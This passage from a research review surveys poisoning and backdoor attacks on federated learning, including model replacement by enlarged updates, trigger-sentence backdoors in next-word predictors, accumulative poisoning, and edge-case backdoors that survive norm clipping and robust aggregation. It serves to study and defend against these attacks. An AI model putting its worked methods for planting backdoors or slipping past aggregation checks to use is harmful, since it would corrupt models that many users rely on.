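The researchers call these semantic backdoors, because the trigger is something in the scene or the sentence and nobody has to alter the input. Anyone who photographs a striped car or types the start of the sentence sets off the backdoor, whereas an attacker who uses special sunglasses as the trigger must wear them in person.

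| | Photographs | Next words |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in the system | 100 | 83,293 |
| Clients in each round | 10 | 100 |
| Server's learning rate η | 1 | 800 |
| Enlargement of the update, n/η | 100 | about 100 |
| Backdoor accuracy right after the round | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Accuracy on the main task | unaffected | unaffected |

In the photograph task, only ten clients took part in each round, but the attacker had to multiply its update by 100 because η was 1. With that setting, the server moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the ten clients' models, so each update had a weight of one hundredth. A plain average would have required η = 10.

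Backdoor accuracy is the share of trigger inputs for which the model gives the attacker's answer. In the single-round test, the researchers ran five ordinary rounds, then the attack, then 95 more rounds without an attacker. Backdoor accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent as soon as the server merged the enlarged update. When one update carried ten backdoors, each with its own trigger sentence, the word predictor gave the attacker's word at least 90 per cent of the time for each, and its accuracy on ordinary posts fell by less than 1 per cent.

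The figure of almost 100 per cent for photographs comes from very few images. CIFAR-10 contains only 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 with striped walls in the background. The researchers kept back three images of each kind and tested the model on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them, so the figure shows only how well the backdoor worked on three cars of each kind. They also gave the attacker all the training images with the chosen feature. They report that the attack still succeeds when honest clients have similar images, but that the global model loses the backdoor faster.

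Some backdoors lasted longer than others. The one with striped walls outlasted the one with green cars, probably because honest clients' pictures were more like the green cars, so their training overwrote that backdoor. Among the sentences, "like driving Jeep" was one of the weakest because many people write "like driving", but it still worked for more than 20 rounds.

In the photograph task, backdoor accuracy dropped after the attack and then rose again without further help from the attacker. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's small training steps, which produced a backdoored model very close to the old global model. Honest clients took larger steps and moved the global model out of that small region, but it had already shifted towards the backdoor and tended to converge on another backdoored model. The word predictor showed no such dip. About 94 per cent of its weights are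 word embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one word, and a client updates only the embeddings of words in its own posts. Honest clients may therefore leave the weights behind a rare trigger sentence unchanged for many rounds.

### Why the timing of the round matters

The derivation assumed that honest updates cancel, but early in training they do not. Suppose the weight in the example is 2.0 and is moving toward 3.0, and the nine honest phones all submit about 2.5. The attacker's 5.0 then brings the average to about 2.75 instead of the target of 2.3, and the following rounds will push the weight further from that target.

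Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the pasta backdoor at different points in a 10,000-round run. The global model quickly lost backdoors planted in the very early rounds, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

An attacker cannot choose which round a compromised phone joins, but because online training never stops, most rounds in a long-running system come after the model has converged. If a server picks 100 of 83,293 clients at random each round, a given client has about a 70 per cent chance of taking part at least once in 1,000 rounds.

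Concept drift should make the attack temporarily harder. When many people start using a word in a new sense, their updates point the same way again, as they did early in training. The attacker's estimate would then be less accurate, and honest updates would probably overwrite the backdoor sooner. The experiments did not include drift, so it is hard to say how much it would matter.

### One sandal, many rounds

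In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018, published at a conference in 2019), Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues also studied a single malicious client that enlarges its update. The attack was narrower than a backdoor because it aimed to make the global model misclassify one particular image, without any trigger that would work on other images.

Their main experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale training images of clothes and shoes. Ten clients each held a random share of the images, and all took part in every round. The attack aimed to make the model classify one image of a sandal as a sneaker. In each round, the malicious client trained its model to give that answer and multiplied the resulting update by ten to cancel the effect of averaging. The researchers also studied systems of 100 clients, with a tenth selected each round, and a second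 task that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000.

The global model's confidence that the sandal was a sneaker reached 0.63 at step 2 of training, 0.93 at step 3 and 0.99 at step 4. The model still learned to classify other images well. Data poisoning failed. The researchers added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the client's roughly 6,000 training images, and the global model still classified the sandal correctly. In ordinary training on one machine, around 50 poisoned examples can be enough for data poisoning to succeed.

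The attack acted over many rounds, so these figures do not measure what one submission can do. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' main objection to the attack is that the attacker has to take part in every round, because the network soon loses what it learned from the enlarged update. Bhagoji and colleagues object that model replacement does not work before the global model has converged. Their own client attacked from the beginning of training, when the honest updates were still large, and made up for that by repeating the attack. Repetition suits a company that takes part in every round of a small consortium, but model replacement is better suited to a phone that the server selects once a year.

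The enlarged updates were also easy to recognise. The malicious client's local model was much less accurate on ordinary images than the global model, so a server that tested each local model separately would have noticed it in every round. Both research groups then trained malicious updates to look like normal ones, and these updates passed many of the checks the groups tried.

### How long the effect of one round lasts

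Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, asked why honest training does not simply repair the damage. They compare the global model with the one that the server would have had without the attack, and call the difference between their weights δ. Imagine that an honest client trains both models on the same data. The two gradients differ by about H · δ, where H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that records how the gradient changes when the weights change. After one training step with learning rate η, the remaining difference is

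new δ ≈ δ − η · H · δ

If honest data are sensitive to the weights the attacker changed, H · δ is large and the difference shrinks; otherwise, H · δ is close to zero and the difference stays. For example, with a single weight and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the difference if H is 2, leaving about 1 per cent after 20 steps. If H is 0, the whole difference remains after any number of steps. Honest clients have no examples of the attacker's chosen input, so their data contain no evidence that the weight is wrong.

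Sun and colleagues checked this in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST with ten attack rounds. The size of H · δ was 3.56 after the first attack, in round 5, and at most 0.07 after each of the other nine. They then had honest clients add random noise to the weights that their training hardly changed. This removed the attack's effect within one round when clients had similar data and within five when they did not, and it reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. The damage disappeared when they disturbed those weights, which is good evidence for the explanation.

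Without the noise, the effect lasted longer. The researchers tried two forms of robust aggregation, which limit the influence of outlying local models. Under both, a single targeted image was still misclassified with more than 50 per cent confidence ten rounds later. When the attackers targeted ten images, the effect wore off after five to somewhat more than ten rounds. Misclassifying ten images requires changes to more weights, and honest training is more likely to change some of them. Targeting fewer images thus makes the damage last longer, as well as making it less visible. However, five of the ten clients in each attack round were malicious. The explanation should also hold for a single malicious client, since the equation does not depend on how δ arose, but the number of rounds may differ.

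Later work pays more attention to how backdoors fade. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in a Reddit word predictor and then withdrew the attacker. The accuracy of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50 per cent after 11 rounds and to zero after 24, while a version designed to last stayed above 50 per cent for 67 rounds. The attacker had taken part in at least 40 rounds, which established these backdoors more firmly than a single submission would, although the server also clipped the updates. In *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for such attacks, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that the *Neurotoxin* experiments used the same data to train and measure the backdoor, which may have inflated the results.

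A weaker backdoor can last longer than a stronger one. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied four organisations that jointly train a detector of crimes in surveillance video. One of them is malicious and wants the detector to miss crimes filmed in low light. When it attacked continuously, the detector missed up to 77 per cent of these crimes. When it attacked occasionally, the miss rate peaked at 57 per cent but stayed above 25 per cent for an average of 336 rounds after the last attack. In one configuration, the rate took 250 rounds to fall below 25 per cent after occasional attacks, compared with 53 after continuous ones. Part of that 25 per cent may be ordinary error, since any detector misses some crimes in dark scenes. An attacker that is one of four clients and attacks repeatedly is also in a far stronger position than one phone in a single round.

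How long a given number of rounds takes depends on the system. Google's Japanese keyboard run completed about one round every 18 minutes, so 20 rounds at that pace take six hours. Zhang and colleagues note that a backdoor may be gone before the operator releases a model to users, because training normally continues in the meantime. In a system that runs one round a day and gives every client the result, 20 rounds take almost three weeks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round. One round may be enough to get an intrusion past a detector, but it is too short for an attacker who wants to influence what millions of people type.

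### How realistic researchers consider it now

By 2025 and 2026 many researchers regarded model replacement as an unlikely attack on a working system. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, call it highly effective but "less realistic in practical federated learning systems". They say it typically requires privileged access and precise control over the aggregation process. They take this view from a 2022 study and do not test it. This view overstates what the attack needs, because the client in the original experiments had no control over the aggregation. It needed a rough idea of n/η and a model close to convergence. Their other reservation, that a lone client's backdoor may vanish as honest training continues, has better support.

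In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a practical attacker should never enlarge an update, because doing so can noticeably reduce accuracy on the main task. This contradicts the 2018 results, but both may be right. Model replacement makes the attacker's copy the global model, so the global model is only as accurate on the main task as that copy, and a client with few examples of its own may well train a poor copy.

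They also object that researchers defend enlargement by assuming secure aggregation, whereas more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed, five of the nine in their table, do not offer it. Three of those five do list homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers and can also keep individual updates hidden. The table is also somewhat encouraging for attackers, because all nine platforms offer plain federated averaging and only two list any defence against poisoning. Even a server that can see individual updates will not stop an enlarged one unless it is set up to check for it.

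Their third argument is that servers pick clients at random. If a server picks 10 per cent of clients each round, a given client has a 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent, chance of being picked in five consecutive rounds. This is a strong objection to attacks like the one on the sandal, but it barely affects an attacker who needs only one round, since the same client has a 65 per cent chance of being picked at least once in ten rounds. Dao and colleagues likewise consider random selection over many rounds the more practical test and make it their main one. When they test model replacement in a single round, they let the attacker control 10 per cent of all clients.

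Chen and colleagues ran experiments with 100 clients that had different data and unreliable connections, and made between 1 and 10 per cent of them malicious. Model replacement was largely ineffective on shopping records and weak on hospital records. On photographs and text, several of the backdoor attacks they tried still worked well. The result for model replacement is hard to interpret because the attack works by enlarging an update, but they exclude enlarged updates from their practical setting and do not state what enlargement factor, if any, they used.

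*CARVY-FL* (2026) proposes a defence based on voting among groups of clients. It still treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as the main threat, because this attack can succeed without noticeably reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

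## One bad update in a learner fed by live data

In the backdoor experiments, each client had a fixed set of photographs or posts and trained on it whenever the server picked that client. Research on federated learning usually assumes fixed data, which Gogineni (2022) calls unrealistic for many applications. In an online system, clients train on newly arrived data, and the global model keeps changing. An attacker can use earlier rounds to make the model easier to damage in a later one, but new honest data can also undo the effect of a bad update. Because waiting for slow machines delays everyone, some servers merge submissions as they arrive, sometimes one at a time.

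### A sudden fall prepared over many rounds

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, tried to destroy as much accuracy as possible in one update step. Operators of live systems often monitor accuracy, so they have time to stop an attack that lowers it gradually, but not one that makes it collapse in a single step.

A training step on a batch of data changes the model's error on ordinary inputs by roughly

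change in error ≈ −β · (g · h)

Here β is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the error on ordinary inputs, and h is the gradient on the batch. The product g · h is found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. In normal training the gradients point in similar directions, so the product is positive and the error falls. An attacker with one step can choose only h. But both gradients also depend on the model's current weights, which earlier updates can change. Pang and colleagues therefore added an "accumulative phase", a long run of altered updates that keep the model's answers correct while making it sensitive to one particular later batch.

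For a single weight and a learning rate of 0.1, the step lowers the error by 0.025 if g and h are both 0.5. If the attacker reverses h to −0.5, the error rises by 0.025. If preparation has brought the model to a point where g is 3 and h is −4, the step raises the error by 1.2, even though the model's accuracy had not dropped before that step. Norm clipping to a length of 1 would cut h to −1, and the error would still rise by 0.3. The formula is accurate only for small steps, so it explains the direction of a large change in error better than its size.

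One test used CIFAR-10 in a simulation of federated learning that limited every update to a length of 10. Without preparation, one poisoned update reduced accuracy from 83.4 to 72.1 per cent. After 1,000 preparatory steps, accuracy was still 82.1 per cent, but one more step on ordinary, unaltered images reduced it to 27.7 per cent. The same test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used 200 preparatory steps.

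| Dataset | Limit on each update | Accuracy after one poisoned update, no preparation | Accuracy after one step, with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |
| MNIST | none | 31.9% | 22.5% |
| MNIST | 10 for any one weight | 89.2% | 22.5% |
| MNIST | 1 for any one weight | 98.1% | 32.9% |
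| MNIST | 0.1 for any one weight | 98.3% | 51.3% |

The mildest poisoned updates left the MNIST model at about 98 per cent accuracy, so it started at roughly that level. The researchers report the prepared MNIST model's accuracy only after the final step, so part of its fall may have come earlier.

The third column shows the most that an attacker with one submission and no helpers can achieve. When the server accepted updates of any size, a single poisoned update reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes. If the server clips updates to a length of 1, the same attacker achieves nothing. Preparation helps an attacker mainly by getting past such a limit. Tighter limits also help against a prepared attacker, but they slow down learning from honest clients.

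The damage also grows with the length of the preparation. In a separate test, an ordinary final batch did no harm after 50 preparatory steps, leaving accuracy at 84.1 per cent, but it left accuracy at 63.0 per cent after 200 steps and 41.7 per cent after 500. With a poisoned final batch, accuracy after the same numbers of steps was 68.7, 34.4 and 15.6 per cent. So the final update contributes to the damage, but most of the fall in the headline result was set up in earlier rounds.

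Those rounds require far more access than one compromised client has. 1,000 rounds would take twelve and a half days at the pace of Google's Japanese keyboard run, and almost three years in a system with daily rounds. The attacker in the simulation also steers the combined update in every round. An attacker who controls only some of the clients has to offset the honest clients' updates, which requires knowing them in advance. The intruder in the launch-detector study could not do that.

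An attacker who can alter only the training images does much less damage. Pang and colleagues tested this in ordinary online learning, using barely visible pixel changes. One altered batch reduced accuracy from 83.4 to 80.9 per cent. When the attacker had first prepared the model, the final step reduced it from 80.2 to 69.1 per cent. In another test the attacker could alter only a tenth of the images in each batch, and accuracy still fell from 81.4 to 75.1 per cent. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), a follow-up on detecting the attack, notes that spreading the effect over many states of the model avoids conspicuous changes to any one sample.

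The round in which accuracy collapses may contain nothing wrong, and an investigator who examines its submissions could find only honest-looking data. Restoring the previous global model would not help much, because that model is already primed. The operator would have to restore a version from before the preparation began, but could not tell from accuracy records when that was.

### Clients that send only part of the model

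Gogineni proposed partial sharing to reduce traffic in online federated learning. In each round, a client exchanges only a few of its weights with the server and keeps its own values for the rest. In *Analyzing the Impact of Partial Sharing on the Resilience of Online Federated Learning*, Lari, Gogineni and colleagues (2024) found that partial sharing also weakens model poisoning.

Their clients learn a much simpler model than an image classifier. At every moment a client receives some measurements x and a response y, for example five sensor readings and the power a machine is using. The same five weights w link the two everywhere, apart from random noise:

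y = w · x + noise

The client first builds a working copy v, which takes the shared weights from the global model and the others from the client's own last model. It then compares its prediction with the response and corrects itself:

error = y − v · x

new local model = v + μ · error · x

The step size μ sets how strongly the learner reacts to an error. If a learner with a single weight of 0.40 receives a measurement of 2 and a response of 0.9, it predicts 0.40 × 2 = 0.8, and the error is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If μ is 0.15, the new weight is 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.43.

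The server then sets each global weight to the average of the clients' values in that round, using the old global value for any client that did not send that weight. If the old value is 0.40, one of five clients sends 0.43, and the other four send nothing, the new value is (0.43 + 4 × 0.40) / 5 = 0.406.

A malicious client in this study adds zero-mean random noise to its local model before sending it. With a variance of 0.25, for example, the noise typically changes a weight by about 0.5. After the server divides by five, the global weight differs from its true value of 0.447 by about 0.1. This error affects all five weights if the client sends the whole model, but only one if it sends a single weight.

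In the researchers' settings, the measurements have an average variance of 0.7 and the noise in the responses has an average variance of 0.015, so the best possible model would have a mean squared error of about 0.015. One noisy submission of all five weights adds about 5 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.035 to that error, and one of a single weight adds 0.007. Partial sharing cuts the immediate damage to a fifth. It also helps afterwards, because a client takes in only part of the contaminated global model. The values it sends next are mostly its own, and they pull the global model back.

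The researchers derived the long-run error when malicious clients keep attacking. It has three parts, which come from noise in the responses, ordinary learning and the attack. Sharing fewer weights increases the part from ordinary learning but reduces the part from the attack by a larger amount. In simulations with 50 clients, of which 5 or 15 were malicious and attacked a fifth of the time, the error rose with the number of weights clients shared.

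In a test with 100 clients and constant attacks, partial sharing had the lowest error of five methods for every number of malicious clients. Without attacks, it had no advantage over sending whole models. However, every method had the same communication budget, so methods that sent whole models had to use fewer clients or fewer rounds, which may explain some of the difference. The test that varied only the number of shared weights is better evidence of the effect of partial sharing.

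The long-run error depends on the number of malicious clients multiplied by the variance of their noise. Five clients with a variance of 0.75 did as much harm as fifteen with 0.25. By the same rule, a single client with a variance of 3.75 could do as much harm as the fifteen. The standard deviation of its noise would be about four times theirs.

But the lone client would have to keep attacking. The error from a single submission fades because the honest data depend on all five weights. At a step size of 0.15, a local training step on these data removes about a tenth of the error in a weight on average. The image classifiers behaved differently because honest training barely changed some of the weights that carried a backdoor.

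Attacks also change which step size works best. Without an attack, the smallest step gives the lowest long-run error, because the model then reacts least to noise in the responses. Under repeated attacks, very small steps correct the attackers' noise too slowly. Lari and colleagues calculated a best step size of about 0.03 for one such case, and the simulations matched this result.

Their attacker is mild because the noise averages zero and so pushes the model in no particular direction. This is why the researchers could prove that the global model is still right on average. An attacker who always pushed the same weight upward would leave a lasting error. The simulated data are also mild. They arrive as a stream, but the true weights never change, so the simulations never combine the attack with concept drift.

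### Servers that do not wait for everyone

The rounds described so far are synchronous, so the server must either wait for the slowest client or proceed without it and waste its work. Two other designs avoid the wait.

| Design | What the server merges | Where the clients started |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | a batch of local models from the same round | the same global model |
| Semi-asynchronous | whatever has arrived when a buffer is full or a set time is up | different global models |
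| Asynchronous | each submission on arrival | different global models |

Suppose a semi-asynchronous server merges every hour, and one client needs three hours to train. If the client starts from the global model at noon, it submits its own model at three o'clock, three rounds behind. Researchers call this lag staleness. If one global weight has meanwhile risen from 2.0 to 2.3, and local training adds 0.05 for every client, the slow client submits 2.05 and an up-to-date client submits 2.35. Both clients are honest, but their values differ by 0.3, which is as far as the attacker wanted to move the weight in the example of the striped cars.

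In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one above, compared honest local models from one round of each kind. The models from the semi-asynchronous round were much more spread out, even though the clients held similar data. A server that rejects outliers has to tolerate this spread or lose its slow clients, and a poisoned model that falls within the spread can go undetected.

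The researchers then attacked a semi-asynchronous system of 60 clients, 12 of them malicious, to ruin its accuracy. When the server set each weight to the median of the local models' values, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by 58.8 percentage points from 89.1 per cent. Six earlier attacks lowered it by at most 7.1 points. When the server clipped updates instead, the new attack reduced accuracy by 12.7 points if clients held similar data and 78.5 if they did not. Against a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, the attack did more damage when clients held similar data (36.2 points) than when their data differed (22.3 points). The damage also grew as the researchers raised the maximum delay, or staleness, from three rounds to six and nine.

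These results are weak evidence about a single submission. The attack ran for 50 rounds, and the malicious clients submitted in every round, while honest clients needed between one and six rounds to train. At those speeds, about 20 honest models arrive per round. The 12 malicious models therefore make up almost 40 per cent of what the server merges, close to the half at which a median fails, though they come from 20 per cent of the clients. A lone malicious client that submitted once would supply one of about 25 models in that round, and this server moved only a fifth of the way towards the merged model each round.

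A fully asynchronous server removes that protection. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, give its rule as

new global model = G − η · u

G is the current global model, u is the update that has just arrived, and η is the server's learning rate. Because u is the only update in the round, the server does not average it with others, and a compromised client has no honest clients to outweigh.

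Model replacement is simpler here because no other client's update dilutes the attacker's, so the attacker only has to offset η. To move a weight from 2.0 to 2.3 when η is 0.01, the attacker submits −30. The only remaining uncertainty is whether other clients have changed the global model since the attacker downloaded it. If they have moved the weight to 2.05, the attacker's update moves it to 2.35 instead of 2.3.

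Most forms of robust aggregation also stop working when a round has only one submission, because they compare the submissions in a round with each other. The median of one value, for example, is that value. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) notes that existing robust methods fail once malicious clients are a majority of those the server has sampled. If the server samples only one client and it is malicious, that condition is met, even if thousands of honest clients could be sampled in later rounds.

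Those clients also get a turn, and each of their updates also counts in full, so the effect of one bad update may not last long. Gao and colleagues did not test this. In their experiments, 10 of the 50 clients attacked throughout training, which on Fashion-MNIST comes to about 4,000 malicious updates in 20,000 rounds. Without a defence, the two attacks that most reduced overall accuracy raised the share of misclassified images from 12 to 90 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A backdoor attack that enlarges its updates worked every time on CIFAR-10, but it also raised the error on ordinary images from 22 to 85 per cent, so any accuracy check would have revealed it.

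Some defences for asynchronous systems give the server trusted examples on which to judge each arrival. Others let several updates collect before merging them, which gives up some of the speed. SecureAFL instead compares a client with its own past:

ratio = (distance between the client's new and last updates) ÷ (distance between the global models they started from)

An honest client's update should change only gradually as the global model changes, so a high ratio is suspicious. The server rejects an update whose ratio is above the 80th percentile of all ratios so far. If every client is honest and conditions are steady, this rejects about one update in five. These false positives do little harm, because the server also uses stored updates to estimate what every other client would have sent, and takes the median of those estimates and the new update. With this defence, the same two attacks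 left the error on Fashion-MNIST at 15 and 18 per cent. On CIFAR-10, they left it at 32 and 35 per cent, down from 84 and 86.

In a system of 50 clients, the server therefore has one new submission and 49 estimates. This should limit a lone attacker's influence, but it also works against an honest client that is the first to see a real change, because the estimates come from updates the other clients made before that change. The method also requires the server to recognise each client and store its past updates, which Google's 2019 system for phones deliberately did not do.

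## One phone among thousands or millions

The systems attacked so far mostly had between ten and a few hundred clients. A phone keyboard can have tens of millions, as in Google's Japanese run. Whether one compromised phone matters at that scale depends on how far one submission can move the global model and how often the server picks that phone. Researchers have argued about whether it matters since 2019, partly because they were measuring different attacks.

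### How far a clipped update can move the model

Model replacement needs an update many times longer than an ordinary one, and norm clipping takes that advantage away. The server measures the length of each update u, written |u|, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the weights. If the length exceeds a limit S, the server shrinks the update to length S and keeps its direction:

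clipped u = u × min(1, S / |u|)

With n equally weighted clients, the new global model is

G + (1/n) · (clipped u₁ + clipped u₂ + … + clipped uₙ)

The attacker's term in this sum is at most S long, and the server divides the sum by n, so one client can move the average by at most S/n, whatever it submits. With ten clients and an S of 0.3, the limit is 0.03. In the example of the striped cars, the attacker wanted to raise a weight from 2.0 to 2.3 and submitted a change of 3.0 to make up for the averaging. The server now cuts the 3.0 to 0.3, and the weight ends up at 2.03, the same as if the attacker had not enlarged the update.

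The limit applies to the total change across the model. An attacker can change one weight by 0.03 or spread the change evenly over 2.7 million weights, changing each by about 0.00002. The formula also assumes that the server counts all clients equally. If the server instead weights clients by the number of examples they report, and the attacker claims 1,000 while nine others have 100 each, the attacker's share is 1,000/1,900, or 53 per cent, and it can move the average by 0.16 instead of 0.03. The server therefore has to cap the reported numbers too.

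A client that takes part k times can move the model by at most k × S/n, so ten rounds could be enough for the full 0.3. It reaches this limit only if all its updates point the same way and honest training undoes none of the change. Xie, Fang and Gong observed in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that the effects of existing attacks by groups of malicious clients tend to cancel out from round to round.

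Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested clipping in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each. In each round, 30 people's clients took part. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, and usually targeted 30 people with about 300 such images in total. Unlike in the 2018 backdoor experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled images of the same kind, so their training could repair the model.

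In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates were shorter than 2. The researchers put an attacker in every round and let it know the limit, so that it could use its full allowance:

| Limit S | Most that one of 30 clients can move the average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | backdoor works |
| 5 | 0.17 | backdoor works |
| 3 | 0.10 | backdoor largely fails, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy |

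When the limit was 5, adding a little random noise to the weights weakened the backdoor further, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Even without a defence, the attack was less effective when attackers were rarer. The researchers compared one attacker in every round (3.3 per cent of all clients) with one in every ten rounds (0.33 per cent). They concluded that reasonable success requires many attackers.

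Clipping takes little computation, but the server has to measure each update first, and secure aggregation prevents that. Clients could clip their own updates, but a compromised one would skip this step. Sun and colleagues suggested that each client could send a cryptographic proof that its numbers lie within the limit. In 2019, researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this.

### Inputs that few honest clients can correct

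The limit S/n restricts how far the attacker can move the model, but the attacker can still choose which inputs the backdoor targets. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues argued in *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020) that a small movement is enough if honest clients almost never have those inputs, because their updates then rarely correct the backdoor.

They call such inputs edge cases. Formally, a set of inputs is a p-edge-case set if each input in it has a probability of at most p, where p is small but above zero. They left out inputs with a probability of zero because those are easier to recognise as foreign. They chose five sets:

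| Task | Chosen inputs | Attacker's answer | Clients in total | Clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Southwest Airlines planes | truck | 200 | 10 |
| Handwritten digits | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 | 3,383 | 30 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | people in traditional Cretan costume | an unrelated class | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mood of tweets | praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | negative | 1,948 | 10 |
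| Next word on Reddit | sentences about Athens | an unflattering word | 80,000 | 100 |

The aeroplane attacker had 784 training images, made by rotating 196 photographs. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so at first no honest client had a picture that could correct the error. The researchers then gave honest clients either half or nine tenths of the special examples, correctly labelled. The backdoor became weaker in all five tasks, though it stayed fairly strong when honest clients had half. This is good evidence that the backdoor survives because few honest clients correct it.

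The digit task allows a close comparison with the 2019 study, since both used 3,383 clients with 30 in each round. Sun and colleagues used a limit of 3 to stop an attacker that took part in every round. Wang and colleagues set a tighter limit of 2, and their attacker took part only in every tenth round, yet the backdoor still worked. The main difference is that honest clients in the earlier study could have 7s in the targeted handwriting, while only the attacker had the Swedish 7s in the later one.

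In experiments on digits, small photographs and tweets, model poisoning also got past the other four defences tested. Data poisoning, which had failed in a single round in 2018, worked against clipping when the attacker took part repeatedly. It usually failed against Krum, a rule by which the server keeps only the local model closest to its neighbours. But when Krum did pick a poisoned model, the attack was stronger than under plain averaging of n local models, because the attacker's share rose from 1/n to 1.

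These results also took many rounds. The researchers varied how often the attacker appeared, from every round to once in a hundred, and found that rarer attacks planted the backdoor more slowly. They also made between 0.5 and 5 per cent of clients malicious and selected clients at random. In a system of 200 clients, 0.5 per cent is a single client, which the server would pick about once every 20 rounds. So one client can be enough to plant a backdoor in a small system over many rounds, but the study does not show that a single submission is enough.

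### What the proofs establish about detection

Wang and colleagues also proved that backdoors exist in any network that is vulnerable to adversarial examples, provided that certain conditions hold. An adversarial example is an input with a small added disturbance that makes the model err, such as a photograph with faint noise. The proof moves the disturbance from the input into the weights. It changes one layer of the network so that the layer treats the plain photograph as it used to treat the noisy one. The change D in that layer's weights W must satisfy two sets of equations:

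D · (layer's input for an ordinary example) = 0

D · (layer's input for a chosen example) = W · (shift that the noise caused in that input)

The first set leaves the model's answers to ordinary examples as they were, and the second produces the attacker's answers. A solution exists whose length is at most

ε × √k / ρ

Here ε is the largest disturbance needed, k is the number of chosen inputs, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix that lists the layer's inputs, which measures how distinct the examples are inside the network. If ε is 0.1, k is 4 and ρ is 2, a change of length 0.1 is enough. If the server clips each update to length 0.3 and averages ten clients, each client can contribute at most 0.03 per round, so the attacker might need four rounds. If the chosen inputs look almost the same to the layer as ordinary ones, ρ is close to zero and the required change may be very large,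 which gives an attacker another reason to prefer unusual inputs.

The equations need a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, counting both ordinary and chosen ones. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist under this condition, but a single phone may have no way to find them, because solving the equations requires everyone's examples.

Wang and colleagues also studied the search for a backdoor in a finished model. They proved that even if the defender has a function that gives the right answer to every possible input, checking whether the network always agrees with it is NP-hard, which means that no known method does this quickly in every case. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once, into a pair of functions that differ on some input exactly when the conditions can all hold. The result applies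 to checks that are guaranteed to work even in the worst case, so it does not rule out tests that find most real backdoors. A real operator, however, has no such perfect function to compare against.

They also argued that a backdoor can be confined to a region of inputs so small that a search is very unlikely to find it. For example, a network might have 100 inputs, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and err only when their average is above 0.9. Random testing would hit that region less than once in a trillion tries. The network's output can be constant everywhere else, so the gradient there can't guide the search.

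A server that can see individual submissions may do better by looking for unusual ones, but it will also reject honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never picked any of the eleven. Multi-Krum, which averages several local models that lie close together, picked them only occasionally, in rounds that included several of the honest ones. In another test, one of 90 honest clients had 588 extra pictures of planes from the airline WOW. Krum excluded both the attacker and this client, and the global model recognised WOW planes poorly.

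### How often the server picks one phone

If the server picks m of K clients at random, a given client has a chance of m/K of taking part in that round. Its chance of taking part at least once in R rounds is

1 − (1 − m/K)^R

Sun and colleagues mention 10 million phones or more as a realistic population, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. With 10 million phones, the chance that a single compromised phone takes part in a given round is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

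| System | Clients in total | Clients per round | Chance in one round | Chance in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch detector | 247 | 247 | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, Sun and colleagues | 3,383 | 30 | 0.9% | over 99.9% |
| Reddit, Wang and colleagues | 80,000 | 100 | 0.13% | 71% |
| Ten million phones | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| Japanese keyboard | 35,500,000 | 6,500 | 0.018% | 17% |

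Real selection is less even than the formula assumes, because some phones are idle and charging far more often than others. Over the 3,000 rounds of the Japanese run, the formula gives each phone a 42 per cent chance of contributing, but only 24 per cent of the phones did, on average a little over twice each. An attacker can easily leave a phone on its charger every night, which probably gives it better odds than the table shows.

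### The case from production systems

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that research on poisoning assumed conditions unlike those in real deployments. Earlier studies of attacks on overall accuracy had assumed that 20 to 50 per cent of clients were malicious, usually out of 50 to 100 in total. Google's phone keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach 25 per cent. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, including Peter Kairouz, who had also worked on the 2019 clipping study.

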